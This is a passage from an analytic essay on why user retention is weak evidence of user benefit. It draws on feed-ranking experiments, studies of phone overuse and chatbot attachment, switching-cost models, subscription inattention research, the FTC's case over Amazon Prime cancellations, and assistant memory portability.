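Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments whose short-run results were misleading. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to show ads). After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

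These experiments are good evidence for waiting longer before judging a change, but weaker evidence about retention, because the public figures are for watch time and activity. Retention affects both, since people who quit watch nothing. If a company averages over everyone who started in the group, the average depends more and more on who is still there as the years pass. But activity would also fall if everyone stayed and scrolled a little less, and we can't tell from the public figures which happened at Facebook. People at the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase long-run retention.

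The largest published effects come from tests of roughly chronological feeds, which put the newest posts first:

| Test | Change compared with the normal feed |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2018, after 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020, average over 3 months | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram, 2020, average over 3 months | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, a group held back since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

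None of these figures is for retention either. Several platforms told the workshop that retention was also substantially lower in their own long-term tests and stayed lower for months or years, but the public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues list doesn't include a retention figure.

Users may prefer the ranked feed, but they may also have used the chronological feed less because it showed them more junk. The normal feeds' ranking includes many terms besides predicted engagement, some of which keep out junk. In the 2020 tests, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

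The experiments show that people keep using a feed more when it is ranked by predicted clicks and comments. Treating this as evidence that they are better off is also circular, because it assumes the disputed claim that more use reflects a benefit to them. A company could ask users about their satisfaction or well-being instead, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect the answers enough for a typical experiment to detect.

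### A model of impulse and choice

Kleinberg and colleagues model what a user gains from a visit when part of it is unwanted. They treat the preferences of the user's deliberate, forward-looking side as what the user really wants, and the impulsive side as interfering with those preferences.

Suppose Lena is watching short videos. While she still wants to watch, an average video is worth v = 3 to her. The time it takes would be worth W = 1 if she spent it on something else. After each video there is an 80% chance (q = 0.8) that she still wants more, so on average she wants five videos. There is also a chance p that a video triggers an impulse to watch the next one, whether or not she still wants to. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, and only impulse keeps her there. On average:

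videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos Lena wants and the second covers the ones she doesn't. Her deliberate side estimates the net benefit in advance, and if it's negative, she doesn't open the app.

| Chance of impulse (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Net benefit | Does she visit? |
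| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 | −1.5 | No |

If Lena keeps coming back, we can infer that her visits are worth more to her than the alternative, but not how much more. She returns just as reliably when p is 0.9 as when it is 0, although at 0.9 she has lost nine-tenths of the benefit. A platform that makes its videos harder to stop watching would see longer visits and steady retention until she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if p is the only thing the platform can change, the value that maximises watching leaves the user with no net benefit.

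The platform couldn't spot the problem from the length of her visits, because better videos would also make them longer by raising v and q together. Longer visits can be worse even when impulse plays no part, for example if a site offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

With many users, retention would give some earlier warning, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Lena, whose time is worth 1 per video, puts up with up to ten unwanted videos per visit before she quits. She would put up with only five if her time were worth 1.5, and with 25 if it were worth 0.5. As p rises, retention should therefore fall gradually, starting with the people who have the best alternatives.

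A field experiment fits the idea that unwanted viewing makes people less likely to return. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied "tolerance", when someone carries on with an item after realising they don't want it. On a video-sharing platform with millions of users, they trained recommenders to treat signs of tolerance separately from real interest. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, a large gain for this field. However, they warn that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives.

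Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that only the deliberate side decides whether to open the app, but people can also open it out of habit. The model also assumes that Lena can predict how a visit will go, and that past visits don't change what she wants later. If these assumptions are wrong, returning is weaker evidence of what users want than the table suggests.

### An experiment on phone use

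In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested similar assumptions with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers looked for *habit formation*, where using an app today makes a person want to use it more later, and *self-control problems*, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

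To measure habit formation, they offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, when a response to the money alone should have ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a separately randomised group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. The tool blocked an app once the user reached its limit, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. Average use across the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool,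 which they would have no reason to do if they always did what they had planned.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because habit amplifies the problem over time. Extra use today makes extra use tomorrow more likely.

The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, which supports the assumption that Lena knows roughly what a visit will be like. Participants also correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut back in preparation when the researchers announced the payments three weeks ahead. Their response was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for how today's use affects tomorrow's. This suggests that the decision to open the app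 isn't purely forward-looking.

The experiment measured minutes, so we can't say how many of the unwanted minutes came from visits that ran too long and how many from visits people would rather not have made. Some returns look automatic. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary by the researchers, reports that over 70% of participants often or always checked their phone immediately after waking. But it also notes that habit can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

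The summary also reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company could see the same retention in both groups.

People can use apps more than they want to and still be better off with them. Paying people to cut back raised their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a modest gain that came mainly from better concentration. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. If these figures are roughly right, most returning users gain something, as Lena does in most rows of the table, but less than they could.

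All these numbers come from volunteers with an average age of 34, studied at the start of the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. Still, reweighting the sample to better match the American population makes the estimated self-control problem larger.

### Liking and wanting a chatbot

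*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined whether heavy use of ChatGPT is associated with worse outcomes. The researchers used software to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. This group would barely affect an average over all users, and a company looking only at retention might count them among its most satisfied customers.

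The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

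The researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, though. A bad month might have made someone both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. There was also no group without a chatbot. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, describes the links with extended use as correlations that are "not causal".

The randomised part of the study gives a more reassuring result. The researchers assigned some participants to type only and others to speak with a voice that was either neutral or emotionally engaging. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for longer than people who typed (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), without any harm that the researchers could detect, although the difference was less than two minutes a day.

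*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Psychologists already distinguish wanting from liking in drug use and gambling, where people can keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and tried to build a relationship with the user. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

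At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Signs of wanting, however, increased. People felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also said they were more likely to seek out AI companionship in future. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

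Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own responses had changed, using sadness at parting as the measure of wanting:

| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wanted it more over time** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanted it less over time** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and wanting moved together. But among those who wanted the chatbot more, about a third liked it less. If wanting brings people back, many returning users in a group like this would be enjoying their visits less than before.

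The 23% figure is weak evidence by itself. If people's ratings had drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of them would still have ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person ended up wanting it more and liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was about one extra person for every 11.

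Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it might partly reflect the end of the study. People could also choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. Overall, 44% did, but on average the rate did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions.

Neither trial measured retention, because the participants had agreed to come back on a schedule. If they had been free to stay away, those who wanted the chatbot more would presumably have returned more often. A company comparing the versions by retention might have picked a warm version even after most of its extra appeal had faded.

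### When a return is good evidence

A return is most informative about what users want when they can easily leave, decide afresh each time, and have real alternatives. Search comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because people search when they have a question and can try another search engine in a few seconds. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a week to fix a spreadsheet, and could easily use a rival, is in a similar position. Recommenders that infer value from return visits work best under these conditions.

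If leaving is hard, a company learns much less from people staying. Omar and Ines renewed their subscriptions without wanting anything from the app, and people may stay on a social network only because their friends do. If opening the app has become automatic, a return may reflect past use more than current preferences. When a lonely person goes back to a companion chatbot every night, this may show only that it's better than an empty evening, and they could keep returning even if it got much worse.

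Returning shows what users want only if they can tell how well the visit went. People can usually tell whether a search found the page they wanted, but it's harder to judge an explanation of a lab result or advice about a break-up. A pleasant but wrong answer may bring someone back as reliably as a good one.

Staying away is ambiguous too. OpenAI says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and the same can be true of fewer visits. Suppose one version of an assistant teaches Ruth to write her own spreadsheet formulas, and another writes them for her every time. The second will probably have higher retention, even if Ruth would rather have learned to write them herself.

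## How friction and switching costs raise retention

Retention also counts people who would have left if leaving were free. Suppose each user has one alternative to a product, such as a rival app or simply doing without. Let a be how much better the alternative would be for that user (negative if it would be worse), and let c be the cost of leaving. The user leaves only if

a > c

Suppose the values of a are spread evenly from −10 to 10 across all users. With no switching cost, the half with a positive a leave. If c rises to 4, only users whose alternative is better by more than 4 leave. They occupy 6 of the 20 points on the scale, or 30%, so retention rises to 70%. If the company improves its product by 4 instead, every user's a drops by 4 and the scale runs from −14 to 6. Again 30% of users have a positive a and leave, so retention is also 70%.

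| | Stay | Stay, but would rather be elsewhere | Average change in benefit per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cost of leaving | 50% | 0% | |
| Cost of leaving is 4 | 70% | 20% | −1.6 |
| Product improves by 4 | 70% | 0% | +2.4 |
| Cost of leaving is 4 and product gets worse by 4 | 50% | 20% | −4.0 |

A team that sees only the retention figure can't tell the second row from the third. In the second row, 20% of users stay although they would rather be elsewhere, and the 30% who leave each bear a switching cost of 4.

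The last row may be the most worrying because retention is unchanged, even though everyone who stays has a product that is 4 worse and everyone who leaves loses 4 by switching. When switching costs are high, retention gives a company much less warning that its product has become worse.

The example compares a and c directly, but people usually bear a switching cost once, while they benefit from a better alternative every month. Someone who would gain 1 a month should accept a one-off switching cost of 4 if they expect to use the alternative for more than four months. In practice people put off switching, so a small switching cost can keep them for much longer than this calculation suggests.

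### Telling inertia from preference

Economists have studied the same problem in markets such as banking, phone contracts and insurance. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes a common pattern in which a firm offers new customers a low price, because they will be worth more to it once switching is difficult, and then charges them more later. Customers don't necessarily lose overall, since firms competing for them can give up some of that later profit by lowering the initial price. But once customers are locked in, the firm has less reason to keep its price low or its quality high.

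It is hard to measure how many customers are locked in. If Lena renews the same health insurance for ten years, she may like it best, or she may not have looked at another plan since the first year. To tell these explanations apart, economists compare people with similar tastes, some of whom have an earlier choice they can keep and some of whom don't.

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel found evidence that employees at a large American employer stayed in health plans for reasons other than liking them. The employer changed its menu of plans and made everyone choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their existing plan, even though prices had changed a lot, while new employees had to choose at the new prices. If established employees had stayed because they liked their plans, similar new employees should have picked the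 same ones, but they chose quite differently. For some employees, one plan had become worse than another whatever happened to their health, yet most people already in it stayed.

Handel estimated that employees acted as if switching plans cost them about $2,000 on average. Paperwork alone wouldn't cost that much, so the figure presumably also reflects failure to notice the price change and reluctance to compare plans. It describes how people behave, so we shouldn't read it as a sum they would knowingly pay to avoid a form.

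Easier switching doesn't always help people. In Handel's simulations, it led healthier employees to leave the generous plans, which raised the premiums for those plans and left employees worse off overall. That result comes from the way insurance spreads costs between healthy and sick people, so a similar effect seems unlikely when someone cancels a video subscription.

### Paying for things people no longer want

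An expiring payment card also forces people to choose, because they may have to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large card network to study ten subscription services. Cancellations were much higher in months when people's cards changed than in other months.

Suppose 4 in every 100 subscribers cancel in an ordinary month, but 20 stop paying in the month when their card changes. Most of the extra 16 had probably stopped wanting the service earlier but kept paying. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary of the research, describes this pattern among people whose cards changed a year after they subscribed. Retention drops suddenly at that point and then resumes its earlier decline, reaching about 35% after two years.

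Sellers can earn a lot from unwanted charges even if people notice them fairly often. Suppose Omar wants a service for ten months, and after that he has a 10% chance of noticing the charge and cancelling each time he makes a monthly payment. On average he makes ten unwanted payments, so the seller earns twice as much from him as if he had cancelled on time. If his chance of noticing were 50%, he would make only two unwanted payments on average.

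Einav and colleagues estimate that obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average. In their 2023 version, they attributed the whole increase to inattention and estimated that it ranged from 14% to more than 200%. Inattention was higher among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they used as a sign of low financial sophistication.

The estimate of a doubling assumes that the number of initial subscribers stays the same. People who expect to forget about a subscription may never start it, so a seller can't count on keeping the whole gain. Some people whose cards change may also want to keep the service but fail to enter the new details, which would inflate the estimate of unwanted subscriptions. The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, commenting on the research in *Discussion*, allows for costs of renewing as well as of cancelling, but still concludes that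 much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers.

Einav and colleagues fit two models to the data, one in which people don't pay attention and another in which they face switching costs. The two explanations call for different fixes. A reminder would help a subscriber who forgot about the subscription, but one who remembers it and dreads cancelling needs a shorter cancellation process.

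If the effort or attention needed to cancel a subscription doubles its revenue, about half of the payments come from people who would otherwise have cancelled. A model trained to maximise renewals would be rewarded for every payment, including those.

### Amazon Prime's cancellation process

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that bundles fast delivery with video and music. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over how it enrolled people in Prime and how it handled cancellations. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) puts the price at $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and Amazon's income from Prime fees at $25 billion a year. It alleges that Amazon judged the Prime team by the number of subscribers, which is higher when more people join or fewer manage to cancel.

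From 2016 until about April 2023, a member who wanted to cancel online had to go through a process that Amazon called Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. By the FTC's count it had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks. On a computer, the usual route went like this:

1. Open the "Account & Lists" menu and find "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column.
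2. Open "Manage Membership" and click "End Membership", the last of three options. This didn't end the membership. It opened the cancellation process.
3. Scroll past a summary of the Prime services the member had used, with links to deals, videos and music, and click "Continue to Cancel". Clicking any of the links took the member out of the process.
4. Scroll past offers of other payment plans and a warning about losing unclaimed offers, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
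5. Choose from five options: get a reminder later, keep the membership, pause it, end it at the next billing date, or end it now.

The FTC stresses that only the last of those five options ended the membership immediately. Ending it at the next billing date also stopped future charges, but without a refund for the current period. Members who paused could restart with one click, and Amazon regularly sent them promotions encouraging them to restart. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight pages and eight clicks. People could join through an Amazon Fire TV but couldn't cancel through one. They could also call customer service, but Amazon required its staff to encourage callers to use Iliad.

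Six clicks take perhaps a minute or two. If members had weighed that effort against saving $139 a year, hardly anyone should have given up, so Iliad probably worked in other ways. Someone who clicked "End Membership" could easily think they had finished, and someone who clicked a link to a film could forget why they had come. The settlement took account of such mistakes. According to the copy of the order in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC settlement information*, members are eligible if they started the online cancellation process without completing it, or accepted an offer to stay by accident. The switching cost in the leaving condition can therefore go unnoticed, since a person who wrongly believes they have cancelled will stay however good the alternative is.

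Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* reports that internal documents obtained by the news site Insider in 2022 showed Prime cancellations falling by 14% after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. If 10% of members would otherwise have cancelled over some period, a 14% fall would reduce that to 8.6% and raise retention from 90% to 91.4%. The fall could have had other causes too, and some members may have stayed because they found a cheaper plan that suited them.

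A better test is whether the people who turned back went on to use the service. Amazon apparently had the data to check. The FTC alleges that in 2020 some share of those who entered Iliad and didn't cancel used no Prime services in the next thirty days. The public copy of the complaint omits that percentage and the share of members who turned back. The complaint also alleges that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented, which doesn't distinguish members who found a better plan from members who got lost.

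Amazon's employees had designed simpler versions of the cancellation process, but the FTC alleges that executives slowed or rejected them because they would hurt profits. The company allegedly handled unwanted sign-ups similarly. According to the complaint, a senior executive told staff at a June 2019 meeting not to address the problem unless they could do so while keeping subscriber numbers up. This launch gate would have blocked almost any real fix, since the subscriber numbers included people who had joined by accident.

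In September 2025 the judge in the case ruled that Prime was subject to the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Courthouse News reported that he found competing evidence on whether Iliad was "simple" and left that question for trial. The trial began on 22 September, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, before a verdict (Goodwin, *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships*, 2025). Two Amazon executives also have to follow the order for three years, but they don't have to pay anything themselves.

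Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted sign-ups or delayed cancellations affected 35 million people, so the refunds would average about $43 each, slightly less than three monthly fees. Amazon must now let people cancel the same way they joined, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly or slow. The company says it has "always followed the law" and works hard to make cancelling simple, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

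Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC was the largest of its kind, but it equals only about five weeks of Prime fees, by the FTC's figure. Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, was in place for about seven years. The friction quite possibly earned Amazon more than it cost, even including the settlement.

### The click-to-cancel rule

Amazon's promise to make cancelling as easy as joining applies only to Amazon. The FTC tried to make this a general rule in October 2024 but failed.

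Since 1973, the FTC has regulated *negative options*, sales terms under which a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. But the 1973 rule covers only one old form, in which a club announces each shipment and sends it unless the member declines. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) notes that in 2024 its staff could find only about 25 sellers subject to the 1973 rule. The new "click-to-cancel" rule would have covered nearly every kind of subscription.

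A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining negative option billing* that the decision was entirely about procedure. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires when a rule's economic impact is above $100 million. The court didn't decide whether companies should be allowed to make leaving harder than joining.

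The FTC restored the old rule in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider (2026). In March it asked the public whether it should write a new one, with comments due by 13 April. Covington's *FTC launches new rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the agency can now propose a full rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing further. The FTC doesn't appear to have published a proposal by late 2026.

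Meanwhile, regulators are using the 2010 law, which requires a "simple" way to cancel, though what counts as simple is open to dispute. In December 2025, the FTC and 21 states alleged that Uber made Uber One subscribers go through at least seven screens and 12 actions to cancel. Mondaq's *FTC And State AGs Continue To Scrutinize Subscription Practices* reports that the complaint alleges up to 23 screens and 32 actions within 48 hours of a billing date. If that is accurate, canceling took the most steps when a delay could bring Uber another payment.

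An October 2026 lawsuit against Toast, which sells software to restaurants, alleges both friction and switching costs. The complaint describes written notices and calls with retention staff, as well as termination fees of $150 for each month left on some contracts. It also alleges that restaurants that had borrowed from Toast's lending arm had to repay the whole balance at once if they switched, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal, State, And Local Regulators Sue Toast Over B2B Advertising And Subscriptions* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

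States and cities are also acting on their own. More than 30 states have laws on automatic renewal, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). New York City's click-to-cancel rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

Rules like this deal with added friction, which is only part of what keeps people from leaving. A one-click exit doesn't help Omar if he has forgotten that he is paying. A rule that made him confirm every renewal would help, but it would also cut off people who wanted to continue and missed the message. The FTC accepts that automatic renewal can benefit customers as well as sellers.

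### Leaving alone and leaving together

A product can be hard to leave because other people use it. If Lena quits a social network that all her friends use, she loses touch with what they are doing there, even if the company makes it easy to delete her account. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for TikTok and Instagram. They ran experiments with US college students, using payments that gave them a reason to answer honestly.

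Brookings (2026), a US think tank, gives these averages for students who used TikTok:

| What happens for four weeks | Value of keeping TikTok |
| --- | --- |
| The student loses access and other users stay | $55 |
| The same, with fewer other TikTok users on campus | $39 |
| Everyone on campus loses access, including the student | −$24 |

The minus sign in the last row means that the students would pay $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for the whole campus, themselves included, even though they saw quitting alone as a loss. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average rose to $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

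A typical student is $55 worse off without TikTok if others stay on it, but $24 better off if nobody has it. Being off TikTok while others stay is therefore $79 worse than being off it along with everyone else, if we treat the averages as describing one student. This cost of being left out is larger than the $55 value the student puts on access.

Averages can hide users who feel differently. According to a summary of a 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an estimated 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. Many users were therefore better off, especially on Instagram.

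This affects how to interpret the earlier finding that people overuse social media but still seem to gain from it. Researchers generally estimate a platform's value to its users by asking how much a person would accept to give it up while others keep using it, as in the first row of the table. An ordinary A/B test has the same limitation. If a company took TikTok away from a random 1% of users, most of them would miss it, and the company could conclude that TikTok makes people better off. The company would have to remove whole groups of friends together to find out how people feel about everyone leaving.

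Agreeing to a shared four-week break is different from wishing a platform would disappear for good, and students who voted to switch it off for everyone may have been thinking of other people's good as well as their own. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* also limits the finding to college students like those in the experiment. Older adults who use a network mainly to keep up with distant relatives might answer differently.

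Still, retention can't be used to detect this kind of trap, because each student who comes back is making a sensible choice given what the others do. In the experiment, the value of access fell by $16 when there were fewer other users, so each departure probably makes leaving a little easier for those who remain. A platform could have steady retention for years and then lose users quickly once enough had left.

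A company can benefit from switching costs without doing anything wrong. Friends are a large part of what makes a social network useful, so people who stay for their friends get real value from it. But the company can't tell from its retention figure whether they would all have been happier on another network.

### What an assistant knows about its user

People's choice of AI assistant depends less on their friends, since they can use one that nobody they know has heard of. Many assistants are free to try, and people can use two at once. An assistant becomes harder to leave mainly because of what builds up as people use it. It may store facts about their work, health or family, and years of conversations, along with instructions, files and connected tools that took time to set up.

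Recommenders also create switching costs as they collect data on a user. A video app with three years of data on Ruth's choices can recommend better videos than a rival she joined this morning, even if the rival has the better algorithm. She would have to put up with worse videos for a while to find out that the rival's algorithm is better.

Memory makes an assistant better, so not all the retention it produces is gaming. The leaving condition helps separate this benefit from the lock-in.

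Suppose again that the alternative's advantage is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across users. If memory makes the current assistant 4 better for every user, retention rises from 50% to 70%, as it would with any other improvement of that size. Now suppose users can take their memory with them, and the alternative can use it equally well. The alternative also becomes 4 better for them, so its advantage is the same as it was without memory, and half of the users leave.

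| | Retention | Average gain per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 50% | |
| Memory that stays behind | 70% | +2.4 |
| Memory that users can take with them | 50% | +4.0 |

Users are better off with either kind of memory than with none. Portable memory helps them more but doesn't raise retention. The 20-point rise from non-portable memory comes entirely from users who would leave if they could take their memory with them. A company that selects features by their effect on retention would therefore prefer non-portable memory, even though it helps users less.

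One reply is that if rivals can copy everything an assistant has learned, its developer has less reason to invest in building that memory, and users may end up with no memory worth moving. That could justify some lock-in, at least for new kinds of memory that are expensive to develop. The argument is weaker for things users wrote themselves, such as messages and instructions.

Some developers let users export their data. OpenAI lets people download their ChatGPT conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced tools to export Claude's stored memories and import memories from another assistant, though it described importing as experimental. European data protection law gives people a right to receive, in a form that other software can read, the personal data they have provided to a company. Under regulators' guidance, this includes data a company collects by observing people, but not what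 it infers from that data. The right should therefore cover a user's messages, but it may not cover an assistant's conclusions about the user's personality.

An export tool makes leaving easier only if the rival assistant can use the file. A page of facts is easy to paste into another assistant, but a thousand old conversations are harder to use because the rival must find the relevant parts and avoid treating last year's plans as current. Custom tools may need rebuilding. We therefore learn little about how freely people can move from the fact that an export button exists. A better test would be to offer a working import tool to a random half of the people who try a new assistant, then compare how many in each half still use that assistant a month later. If the tool made a large difference, losing their stored memory was probably a substantial barrier to switching.

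Even when a user has switched, retention figures may not show it. Suppose Tom moves all his work to a rival but opens his old assistant once a month because it has the history of his knee injury. The developer still counts him as a monthly active user. His visits show that the history is useful to him, but the developer could easily mistake them for evidence that he prefers the assistant as a whole.

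Attachment to a persona may be the hardest thing to transfer to another chatbot. A user can copy a character's name, backstory and favourite jokes, but its way of talking depends on the underlying model, which the user can't copy. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may feel that the copy is a stranger. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness at parting from warm chatbots grew even as the chatbots' extra appeal faded. If that happens with companion chatbots too, users could find it harder to leave even as they benefit less from staying. Some companion chatbots add friction by resisting when a user says goodbye, but attachment to a persona can keep people from leaving without any such tactic. It can also give the company less reason to improve the product, since a user who can't replace the character may put up with a higher price or worse answers.

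## Documented cases in feeds and video apps

Feeds and video apps are usually free and quick to close, so companies can't keep users by hiding a cancel button. They can still keep people using the apps without showing them anything better, by sending alerts, keeping a count that resets when the user misses a day, or playing one video after another so that stopping takes more effort than continuing.

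In the strict sense, a feature games retention if people come back more but, by their own account, are no better off. A feature that raises use doesn't necessarily do this, because people may welcome a reminder. The public evidence rarely includes measurements of both how often people return and whether they say they are better off.

| Device or goal | What it seems to raise | Best public evidence | Gaming in the strict sense? |
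| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent notifications on Facebook | Visits, for some months | Experiment | Yes, at first |
| Instagram's goal of more teen sessions | Visits | Testimony | Not shown |
| Streaks on Snapchat | Daily visits | Allegation | Not shown |
| Autoplay and endless scroll | Length of visits | Testimony and a regulator's preliminary findings | Not shown |

### Notifications

Facebook chooses notifications partly by how likely they are to bring the user back. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the system's predictions, including how likely the user is to want a notification and to open the app after receiving it. The signals include how long the user has been away and which types of notification they have clicked on before.

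In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Meta's analysts describe an experiment in which Facebook sent some people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, so there seemed to be a trade-off between satisfaction and use. The analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end of the year the people in this group were using Facebook more than other users.

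Meta's experiment with notification volume is the clearest public case of gaming in the strict sense. For some months, the normal volume of notifications produced more visits than a smaller volume but left people less satisfied. Meta's staff described the experiment in a short blog post, and outsiders can't check the data, but the company had little reason to invent a result that made its normal practice look bad.

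An invented example shows why a company could easily miss the effect. Suppose Lena opens Facebook 20 times a month on her own and 10 times because of a notification. When Facebook sends her fewer notifications, she opens it only 4 times a month because of them, but she opens it on her own one more time each month than the month before.

| Lena's visits | Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 12 | Whole year |
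| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal notifications | 30 | 30 | 30 | 360 |
| Fewer notifications | 24 | 30 | 35 | 354 |

A two-week test would show a 20% loss. Even a team judged on the year's total would see a small loss, although Lena ends the year visiting more often than before. The results of Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms reversed in a similar way.

A system trained on return times could do worse than a human team here. With Kuaishou's discount, each visit counts 5% less than the one before it. With fewer notifications, Lena makes 159 visits before month 7, so by then the gaps between her visits would have less than a thousandth of the weight of the first gap. A system that used this discount to time notifications would keep sending them.

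Meta's analysts attribute the long-run gain to less disruption, which led people to open the app more on their own. Another possibility is that people who get many alerts learn to ignore them or turn them off, and then miss the few they would have wanted. Both explanations support sending fewer alerts, which the analysts recommend to other companies.

Instagram found that some notifications weren't bringing people back even in the short run. Its engineers had been choosing notifications with a model that predicted clicks. Meta (2022) describes how they switched to estimating what each notification adds:

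added visits = P(opens the app with the notification) − P(opens the app without it)

Suppose Ruth and Lena would respond like this on an ordinary day:

| | Clicks on the notification | Opens the app without it | Opens the app with it | Added by the notification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 80% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Lena | 30% | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

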